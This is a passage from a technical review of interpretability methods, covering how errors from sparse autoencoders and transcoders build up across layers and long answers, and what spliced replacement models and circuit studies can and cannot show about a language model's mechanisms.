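Most of the splices so far replaced activations at one layer, and most of the tests scored a single token or a short answer. But explaining a whole computation takes dictionaries at many layers at once, and people often ask language models for long answers. Both make the test harder, because each dictionary after the first receives inputs that earlier ones have altered, and every odd word choice in a long answer becomes part of the text the model continues from.

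### How errors build up across layers

Suppose a transcoder replaces the MLP at every layer. The first transcoder reads the kind of input it trained on and adds a slightly wrong output to the residual stream. Every later layer, and every later transcoder, then reads a slightly wrong stream. If we treat errors as single numbers, the error after layer $\ell$ is roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\ell} \approx g\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + d_{\ell}$$

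where $d_\ell$ is the new error from this layer's dictionary and $g$ is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives.

If each dictionary in an 18-layer model adds an error of size 1, and each layer multiplies the error it receives by $g$, the total error at the end is 18 for $g = 1$, about 46 for $g = 1.1$, and 8.5 for $g = 0.9$. These totals assume that all the errors point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions and $g = 1$, the total is only $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2. So measuring each dictionary on its own doesn't tell us much about how well all 18 work together.

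The new error $d_\ell$ probably grows too, because dictionaries are usually trained on the original model's activations, and altered activations differ from those. GPT-2's SAEs had a similar problem with passages longer than the ones they were trained on, but here the replacement model produces the unfamiliar inputs itself.

SAEs on the residual stream can also permanently drop information from the prompt, because each one replaces the entire stream. A transcoder replaces only the MLP's output, so it leaves the information already in the stream unchanged.

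Chen and colleagues, whose adapters recovered part of Gemma-2's lost MMLU accuracy, also put several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, then trained low-rank adapters with all the SAEs in place. The SAEs came from an open release and had 50 active latents per token.

| SAEs | Layers | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
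| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 2.9% → 8.6% |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, … 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 0.04% → 6.2% |

These losses include the original model's own loss, but a model with a total loss of 7.83 nats is still useless as a language model. Five SAEs, at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, did even worse than seven, with a loss of almost 10 nats. Predicting tokens only from how common they are, without using the context, would give a lower loss. The choice of layers evidently matters as well as the number of SAEs, though Chen and colleagues don't explain why this set was so bad.

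The adapters lowered the loss so much that three SAEs with adapters gave a lower loss than one SAE without them. Seven SAEs can therefore carry most of the information needed for ordinary prediction, if the model's weights can change to suit them. In the Gemma experiments the adapters were only in layers after the SAE, but in Llama they were in every layer. Llama's early layers could therefore learn to write information in a form that the SAEs reconstruct well, which probably takes the adapted model further from the original.

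### Clean inputs and altered inputs

There are two ways to test several dictionaries together. In the easier one, often called teacher forcing, every dictionary receives the clean activation from a separate run of the original model. In the harder one, the dictionaries run in sequence and each receives the activation that results from the earlier replacements, so only this test runs the model on reconstructions.

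*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a new design, the residualized SAE (ReSAE), on both tests using Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs were at four, five or seven layers, with 160 active latents per token.

| Test | Rise in loss, ReSAEs (nats) | Rise in loss, ordinary SAEs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.026 to 0.058 | Higher than for ReSAEs |
| In sequence | 0.743 to 1.093 | 1.591 to 2.371 |

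ReSAEs raised the loss at least 12 times as much when run in sequence as when run on clean inputs. The typical probability of the correct token fell to 34–48% of its original value with ReSAEs and to 9–20% with ordinary SAEs.

The clean-input test is also a limited test of replacing many layers. An SAE on the residual stream overwrites the whole stream, so the layers after the last selected one run on a single reconstruction, made from clean activations. A ReSAE's reconstruction does inherit some error from the earlier ones. All three sets of layers in Gemma end at layer 26, so the tiny rises in the first row are close to what a single splice at layer 26 would give.

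ReSAEs exploit the fact that much of a later activation is predictable from an earlier one. Poduval and colleagues fit a linear map, $h_{\text{later}} \approx A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c$, and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. When the SAEs run in sequence, this also protects the later SAE from strange inputs. If the earlier reconstruction has an error $e$, and the layers in between pass it on as roughly $A e$, the error cancels in the later SAE's input:

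$$(h_{\text{later}} + A e) - \big(A(h_{\text{earlier}} + e) + c\big) = h_{\text{later}} - A\,h_{\text{earlier}} - c$$

The SAE therefore gets nearly the same input it was trained on. The error remains in the stream because the reconstruction adds the predicted part back, but the SAE doesn't make it worse.

This didn't always help. When SAEs were applied in sequence at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs beat ordinary SAEs only at 160 and 320 active latents per token. Ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest setting, 40. They also explained more of the variance at every setting, so explained variance didn't predict which design would do better at 160 and above.

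Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from all the SAEs together with the sum of the damage from each alone. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum, particularly with few active latents. SAEs at different layers probably drop much of the same information, so the sum includes the same loss more than once. Several dictionaries together can still do far more damage than one.

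### Dictionaries that learn to work together

Transcoders trained together can learn to correct one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in their 67-million-parameter model with transcoders trained to match the model's output. They trained one set on clean inputs and another in sequence, then ran each set both ways.

| Training | Rise in loss on clean inputs (nats) | Rise in loss in sequence (nats) |
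|---|---|---|
| On clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| In sequence | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |

Each set of transcoders did well in the condition it was trained for and very badly in the other. The test condition would have mattered much less if each transcoder had only learned to imitate its own MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained in sequence had learned to compensate for the errors of earlier ones.

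They also trained transcoders one layer at a time. Each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on its own, so four separate increases would total 0.52 to 0.76 nats. Using all four together raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. Unlike in Pythia, the joint increase was about equal to the sum or somewhat larger. Transcoders at different layers replace different computations, so they are less likely to drop the same thing twice.

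A replacement model's loss is hard to interpret without knowing how the dictionaries were trained. A rise of 0.32 nats could mean that four good imitations of MLPs work well together, or that there are four poor ones whose errors cancel out. An ability could survive in either case, but the second is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a single transcoder to explain a single layer.

### Half the predictions at every layer

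The best-known test of a full replacement model comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model. The output that replaces the MLP at layer $\ell$ is a sum of contributions from latents at that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

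where $a^{\ell'}$ is the sparse code at layer $\ell'$. Attention ran as usual on the altered stream, and nothing corrected the errors. With the largest dictionary, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model ranked the same token first as the original on 50% of prompts.

Agreement rose with the number of latents and was lower for per-layer transcoders than for cross-layer ones, possibly because a cross-layer transcoder computes part of each later output from early layers, where fewer errors have accumulated in the residual stream. All of these transcoders were trained on clean activations, so running them in sequence gave them unfamiliar inputs. Training them in sequence might have raised agreement, but it could also have led to the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

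The 50% figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens. Since the original model was right on all of these prompts, the replacement model got half of them wrong. On ordinary text the two models would probably agree well over 50% of the time, because so many tokens are easy to predict.

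By November 2026, some accounts omitted the filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports agreement on about 50% of prompts from the Pile but doesn't mention how Ameisen and colleagues selected them.

Measured agreement can depend on which tokens are scored. For example, if a replacement model agrees with the original on 97% of tokens where the original is at least 80% confident, and on 50% of the rest, scoring only the first group would miss the lower agreement on the others.

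| Test text | Share of confident tokens | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only uncertain tokens | 0% | 50% |
| Ordinary prose | 50% | 74% |
| Highly formulaic text | 95% | 95% |

The same replacement model could get any of these scores.

### Where the 98.7% came from

A much higher figure comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models store and retrieve facts about a user. It reports that a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B, with a transcoder at each of its 28 layers, agreed with the original 98.7% of the time.

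They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks and checked one token per prompt, so the score corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed piece of structured text, just before the first word of the answer. In one task, the only valid answers were ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. These predictions are much more constrained than the ones Ameisen and colleagues chose, so we should expect higher agreement.

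However, easy prompts may not fully explain why the average KL divergence was only 0.0004 nats. Neuronpedia's figure for a single SAE in Gemma-2 2B on general text was 0.10 nats, 250 times as much. It would be surprising if replacing all 28 MLPs did so little damage, even on predictable tokens.

For their main analysis, Mao and colleagues used a version of the replacement model that adds the error terms back and keeps the original attention patterns, so it matches the original model by construction, apart from rounding. Their description of the agreement test doesn't specify whether it included these corrections. If it did, the two mismatches could be rounding errors. They ran everything in a 16-bit number format, and Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at about 1.2% of positions in such a format, close to two in 150.

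This matters because they cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no sign of two of the three tasks' circuits in the 0.6B model. If the test included the error terms, it can't rule that out. Running the same 150 prompts without any corrections would settle the question, and adding a few thousand positions from ordinary text would make the result comparable with other work.

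### Which tokens and which dictionaries

Accuracy also depends on the share of tokens that run on reconstructions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images. CLIP divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and classifies the image from one extra summary token. With transcoders at every layer for the summary token only, accuracy on one benchmark stayed at about 61%, essentially the same as the original model's. Accuracy clearly fell when every token ran on transcoders at every layer, but replacing only the last two layers preserved it even for all tokens.

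This is probably because the patches kept their original MLPs in the first case, so the summary token could still get good information from them through attention. Anyone who claims that a model works with every layer replaced therefore also needs to specify at which tokens the layers were replaced. Most language tasks resemble the harder case, because the answer depends on many words in the prompt.

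Reconstructing each MLP well doesn't guarantee a good replacement model either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacement models that kept only the most active of the original neurons in each MLP, around 50 per token, and passed the result through a trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, these models had lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, even though they left substantially more of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

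The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, while most of the transcoders were ready-made. It still shows that ranking two replacement models by reconstruction error can put them in the wrong order. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Replacing only what reasoning training changed

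No replacement model had to write anything long in these tests. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested long answers in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, but they gave the dictionary an easier task. They started with two pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a reasoning model, which had been trained further to work through problems at length before answering. The pairs were Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B.

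A transcoder adapter learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

where $T$ is an ordinary transcoder. At each layer of the replacement model, the reasoning model's attention adds its output to the stream. The base model's MLP and the adapter then both read the stream, and the layer adds both of their outputs to it. All the original weights stay fixed, and only the adapters train.

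Training minimised the sum of four measures of error, with equal weights, plus a penalty on the latents' strengths:

1. The KL divergence between the outputs of the reasoning model and the replacement model.
2. The squared difference between the two models' residual streams at every layer, relative to the size of the stream.
3. The KL divergence when the replacement model runs the early layers and the reasoning model finishes the computation.
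4. The KL divergence when the reasoning model runs the early layers and the replacement model finishes.

The last two, called bridging losses, use one randomly chosen layer as the crossing point at each training step. They penalise adapters that work only in combination with other adapters, which should discourage the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found. Because the whole replacement model runs during training, each adapter also learns from inputs that earlier adapters have altered.

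Hu and colleagues compared the adapters with the base model and with a hybrid, the reasoning model with all its MLPs replaced by the base model's. They also trained the hybrid's MLPs directly, without sparsity, to see how well any method could do with the same data. They measured top-1 error on 5 million tokens written by the 7B reasoning model. Top-1 error is the share of tokens on which a model's top-ranked token differs from the reasoning model's.

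| 7B model | Top-1 error | Answers that fell into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% |
| Base model | 39.2% | – |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active latents | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, about 10 active latents | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid with trained MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% |

Sparsity accounts for very little of the 9.2% error, since training the MLPs without it still left 8.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the training data. They trained their adapters on 50,000 answers by QwQ-32B, whereas the 7B reasoning model was trained on 800,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1.

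The models then answered questions from four benchmarks: MATH500, two sets of competition mathematics problems (AMC23 and AIME25), and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The 7B adapter models wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. With 1.4 active latents on average, the adapter model scored 55.2% across the four benchmarks and wrote 7,216 tokens per answer. The hybrid scored 29.4% and wrote 1,237 tokens per answer.

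The 7B adapters were still less accurate than the reasoning model, by about as much as the hybrid with trained MLPs. The 32B adapters nearly matched their reasoning model, QwQ-32B, which also generated the answers they were trained on, so there was no mismatch in training data. This fits the explanation that mismatched data lowered accuracy at 7B, although the larger model and wider adapters could also account for the smaller gap. AIME25 has only 30 questions and AMC23 has 40, so a difference of several points on either could easily go undetected.

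### Why a 9% error rate doesn't ruin a long answer

At error rates between 9.2% and 13.6%, the adapter model's top-ranked token differs from the reasoning model's at roughly 640 to 950 places in a 7,000-token answer. If every difference were an irreversible mistake, no answer of that length would be correct.

Many disagreements are harmless because the reasoning model gave the top words similar probabilities. Hu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens but still allows others. If the reasoning model gives two words probabilities of 52% and 48%, it picks the first about 53% of the time and the second about 47%, so it would often write something different on a second attempt. An adapter model that swaps those probabilities counts as making a top-1 error, but the chance of picking each word changes by only about six percentage points.

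Errors inside the network also can't build up indefinitely as the answer gets longer, because each new token starts from its exact embedding and passes through only 28 layers. Attention does read the altered vectors of earlier tokens, but those have been through at most 28 layers too. A longer answer does give the model more chances to write something wrong.

The model's own text can still mislead it, and self-correction seems to explain less of the adapters' success than one might expect. The adapter model wrote "wait" about 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens, but when Hu and colleagues traced one such "wait", they found no sign that the adapters had checked the answer before it. Removing the 5,623 latents most involved in hesitation cut answers to less than half their length in some cases. Accuracy held on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME25. The base model's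 MLPs could still be doing some checking that this analysis doesn't detect.

The same experiments show that answer length is a poor measure of whether reasoning survived. With only the 811 latents that respond to the prompt's formatting, the model scored 46.5%, about two thirds of the way from the hybrid's score to the full adapter's, though its answers averaged only 1,504 tokens. Perhaps these latents mainly stop the hybrid from getting stuck repeating itself, which it did in almost a third of its answers.

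The adapter models differ most visibly from the original in how often they repeat themselves. With 1.4 active latents, 8.3% of all answers and 17.7% of those on AIME25 ended in a loop. The 7B reasoning model almost never did this. The scoring program cut each looping answer off where the repetition began and searched the remaining text for a result. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed the change, because accuracy varied much less than the rate of repetition. One possible reason is that the loops mostly occurred on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

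### Why adapters say little about full replacement

In these experiments, the base model's MLPs still supply grammar, mathematical facts and everything else the model learned before reasoning training. If an adapter outputs nothing, the result is the hybrid, which agrees with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens and solves 56% of MATH500. An ordinary transcoder replaces the MLP, so if it outputs nothing, the MLP's entire contribution is lost.

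The densest adapters removed about two thirds of the hybrid's top-1 error, reducing it from 28.5% to 9.2%, and the sparsest removed about half. That is a good result for so few latents. The adapters use 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, while transcoders that replace a whole MLP typically use 20 to 200. But the number is small mostly because reasoning training changed the model so little.

The adapters' 91% agreement is also not comparable with the 50% for Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the easy tokens, while Hu and colleagues counted every token in the reasoning model's answers. Even the base model, with no adapter, agreed on 61% of those tokens.

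Hu and colleagues claim that internal errors "do not accumulate beyond what is reflected in the final output". Their evidence is that replacing only some of the layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them. This is good evidence that late adapters weren't cancelling the errors of early ones, because if they had been, using only the early ones should sometimes have given a higher divergence. The divergence still rose steadily as they replaced more layers, so the result doesn't mean that errors stay constant with depth.

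The training method may well transfer to full replacement models better than the result does. The bridging losses and training in sequence both address problems that those models have, and neither is limited to adapters. A useful test would be to train ordinary transcoders for the same 7B model in the same way, with no base MLPs to fall back on, and run the same four benchmarks.

### Other tests of long outputs

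No one seems to have published benchmark scores for a language model that writes long answers with a dictionary in place of every MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues come closest, with sample texts from a 67-million-parameter model running on its decomposed weights, most of which they judged similar to the original model's. Their method decomposes attention as well as the MLPs, so it replaces more of the model than transcoders do. But they didn't score the samples, and a model this small has few advanced abilities to lose.

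An image generator shows more clearly what full replacement can do to a long computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four passes. Transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs, with no error terms, so errors could build up across the layers and from one pass to the next. The sample images kept their overall composition, object positions and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

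If text behaves the same way, a full replacement model might keep the topic, tone and structure of an answer while getting names and numbers wrong. Those errors would do little harm to a short story but would ruin most mathematical proofs. Reading a few samples for fluency wouldn't reveal them, so a test on text would need questions with answers that a program can check.

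## Can a dictionary that loses abilities still explain the model?

Anthropic's replacement model gave the same top token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues still used dictionaries of this kind to explain how models complete acronyms and add two-digit numbers. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to trust such explanations.

On one view, a dictionary is a tool for finding latents, and nobody needs to run the model on its reconstructions. Researchers can keep the error term, so that the model behaves normally, and judge the latents by whether they help with some task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a classifier trained to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the right answer. A person looked through the latents that the classifier relied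 on and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. Switching these off made the classifier generalise better, and the dictionary never had to reproduce the classifier's behaviour by itself.

The opposing view is that if splicing reconstructions into the model removes an ability and adding back the error term restores it, the error term must contain something the ability needs. An explanation built from latents is then incomplete for that ability. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object to "uninterpretable error terms" and prefer to explain a model through its own MLP neurons, which leave no error.

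The splicing argument needs further evidence, though. A failed ability shows that the error term affects the model's behaviour, but not that the error contains information the latents lack. Suppose the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = 0.7x$, so the error term is $e = 0.3x$. The model might fail because the vector is too short, and adding $e$ would fix it, even though $e$ contains no such information.

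### How circuit studies keep the error term

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues build circuits from latents. They write the activation at each site as the latents' contributions plus the error term, and treat every latent and every error term as a node. To score a node, they take a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", copy the node's value from one run into the other, and estimate how much this shifts the model's preference between "has" and "have". Nodes with a large enough effect enter the circuit. These can include error nodes, although in Gemma-2-2B each error node is a vector of 2,304 numbers with no interpretation.

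Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the factors it uses to rescale activations, and the output $y$ of each MLP.
2. Put the cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the recorded output and the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$ as a constant.

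Each MLP's output is then $y$ again, so all activations and predictions match the original model's exactly. With attention frozen, latents affect one another linearly, so we can add up how much each one contributed to the answer. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) spliced SAEs into all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and held the error terms fixed. The model's outputs didn't change, although the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. As with any splice that keeps the error term, this exact match is not evidence that the dictionary retains anything.

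Freezing attention also gives the local model some abilities that the dictionary doesn't have to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the central step in induction. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the text after "(B)" without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

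The graphs do at least show how much they leave unexplained. In one example, where the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which have no inputs and so can't be traced further.

In another case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software with its letters scrambled, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active just before the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal latents. The critics' argument applies well here, since the latents can't explain how the model recognised the disguised request.

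### What happens without the error terms

Marks and colleagues measured how well a circuit works alone with a score called faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb form, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every node outside the circuit held at its average value, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node held at its average. With error nodes allowed, about 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B.

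Removing the error nodes on the residual stream "severely disrupts the model", while removing those on MLP and attention outputs does less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of scoring nodes. Lieberum and colleagues similarly found that residual-stream SAEs damage Gemma 2's predictions the most.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, tests Gemma-2 2B on continuing sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". Replacing the residual-stream error at the last token with its average value lowered faithfulness to 0.13 when done at every layer except the final two, and to about 0.3 when done only at layers 11 to 18.

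The project then left those errors out but restored about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and faithfulness returned to between 0.75 and 0.9. The dictionary therefore had latents for most of what the model needed at that depth, but the model couldn't compute them properly without the earlier errors. An explanation based on latents could correctly identify the information that decides the verb and still miss much of how the model computes that information.

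Part of the explanation may be that reconstructions without their errors are unfamiliar inputs for the later layers, as one reader suggested. But copying an error term from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors also carried information about the sentence itself.

Average faithfulness can also mislead. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on the full set of 50,538 prompts, but only 0.53 on the 16,433 where the model clearly preferred the right verb. On those prompts, it worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the other half. The higher average came largely from prompts where the model had hardly any preference, so that the formula divided by a number close to zero. (Retention on WinoGrande became meaningless for GPT-2 for the same reason.)

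The latents still matter. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few nodes, even though they left all the error terms in place. The error terms alone couldn't do the task either.

Smaller circuits could justify accepting a dictionary's error term, but Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be small too. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on a verb task. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance on the same kind of task. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead of its outputs, which made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. But it is still harder to say what a neuron does. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated Pythia's latents as significantly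 more interpretable than its neurons.

### The same answers by a different route

A dictionary could pass every behaviour-level test with no error terms and still give the wrong explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs.

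*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy model whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does this in two steps. The first layer makes the separate comparisons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
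$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1 and the answer $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and the answer is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this model reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, so retention was 100%. But it used no latents in the second layer, so its circuit has one step where the model has two. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output.

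We can see the difference by setting $e$ to zero in the same example before the second layer reads it. The original model's answer drops to 0, but the answer in the transcoder's version stays at 1 because it never depended on $e$.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut during training. The penalty for an active latent depends on the combined length of all the directions it writes. If one latent writes equally strongly to four layers, that length is only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as large as for one layer, while four separate latents would incur about four times the penalty of one. Real language models have far more than 16 possible inputs, so a complete lookup table may not be feasible, but the incentive is the same.

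There is some evidence of this in real models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. The two designs also differed on how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, but the per-layer version included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". It also shifted the model's predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in a made-up licence that the model can't have memorised. Nobody knows the true mechanism, but these results favour the per-layer account.

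Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. When their model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. Shorter paths may also inflate the cross-layer design's scores. For the "telephone" prompt, latents and prompt tokens accounted for 80% of the inputs to important nodes with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with per-layer ones, but the share of influence traced back to the prompt was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. If each step loses about a fifth to errors, a cross-layer path of 2.3 steps keeps about 60% and a per-layer path of 3.7 steps keeps about 40%. These path lengths are averages from another of their examples, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the cross-layer graph may look more complete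 mainly because it has fewer steps.

### Checking the mechanism by perturbing it

Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the replacement's inner workings, as well as its outputs, match the original's. The local replacement model always matches the original on an undisturbed prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues test faithfulness by disturbing both models.

In one test, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the original model's later latents changed. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical order. That is decent, but part of the test is easy because, with attention frozen, a latent's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph. Only effects that pass through intermediate latents really test the graphs.

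A stricter test is to make the same change in the original and local models and compare how their activations respond. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they matched the original's top token more often. So even in a real language model, a dictionary can preserve more of the model's behaviour without reproducing its mechanism more closely.

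Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and check the important steps by intervening in the original model. These checks are also fairly coarse, because the researchers usually changed several latents at once and often had to push them to negative values instead of zero to get a clear effect.

Getting the expected effect on the output isn't enough to establish the circuit either. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce, on open models, Anthropic's finding that a model plans a rhyme before writing the line. The interventions changed the output in the same pattern as in Anthropic's work, but the study couldn't find latents for the planned word at the line break, where Anthropic had reported them.

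One possible remedy is to train the transcoder directly on the mechanism. A preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, suggests doing this by Jacobian matching. The Jacobian describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input, so a transcoder with the right Jacobian responds to those changes as the MLP does. In the toy model this should penalise the shortcut, provided that training treats each layer's input as able to change separately.

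### What is in the error term?

If we could say what the error contains, we might be able to predict which abilities a splice will damage. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to break it down, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the error from the original activation:

$$e = Bx + n$$

The linear part, $Bx$, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The nonlinear part, $n$, is the rest of the error. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. When a small SAE reconstructed a token badly, larger SAEs tended to as well.

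Engels and colleagues think the linear part contains directions that the SAE hasn't learned yet, while much of the nonlinear part comes from the SAE's own approximation. Several comparisons support this:

| Comparison | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Size as the SAE gets wider, at fixed sparsity | Shrinks | Roughly constant in middle layers |
| Variance left unexplained by a new SAE trained on it | 54% | 59% |
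| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 points higher | Lower |
| Share of the rise in loss | In proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more | In proportion to its size |

A wider dictionary should therefore recover some, but probably not all, of what is missing. The differences in the middle two rows are small, so they are unlikely to separate missing directions cleanly from approximation error.

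We can't tell from this which abilities depend on information in the error. A missing direction for a rare city and one for a common punctuation pattern would both be in the linear part. The loss figures don't identify these abilities either, because they are averages over general text.

The verb experiments point to a third possibility. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggests that the errors may contain unfinished steps of a computation spread over several layers, and training an SAE on any one layer does little to make it learn those steps. This is speculative, and the project's researchers don't fully agree on it.

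A better test would add back one part of the error at a time and run the spliced model on a task. If the linear part, $Bx$, restored the ability, the likely cause would be missing directions. If the nonlinear part restored it, the model might just need inputs closer to the ones it was trained on. The test would need controls, because $Bx$ is computed from the original activation and could bring back information the latents already had.

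### Which uses need retention?

Monitoring for a single concept doesn't require a dictionary that preserves the model's abilities. A monitor only reads how strongly a latent activates, so it should be judged by how many real cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. But an inactive latent is weak evidence that the concept is absent, particularly on unusual text like the scrambled malware request. A classifier trained on labelled full activations can use information that the dictionary leaves out, and Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform dictionaries.

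Steering doesn't require the dictionary to preserve the model's abilities either, as long as we keep the error term. A steering edit succeeds if it changes the intended behaviour without damaging others. But removing information is harder than adding it. Switching off every gender latent in the profession classifier doesn't remove any gender information in the error term, so to show that the classifier no longer uses gender, we need to test it on people whose gender and profession don't fit the pattern in its training data.

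For tracing one prompt, the dictionary's errors on that prompt matter more than its general retention score. If little of the influence starts at error nodes, and interventions in the original model confirm the main steps, the explanation may be good even if the dictionary fails on other tasks. But it may not extend to similar prompts. Li and Subramani looked for latents that recur across examples of indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own most important latents cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ from example to example.

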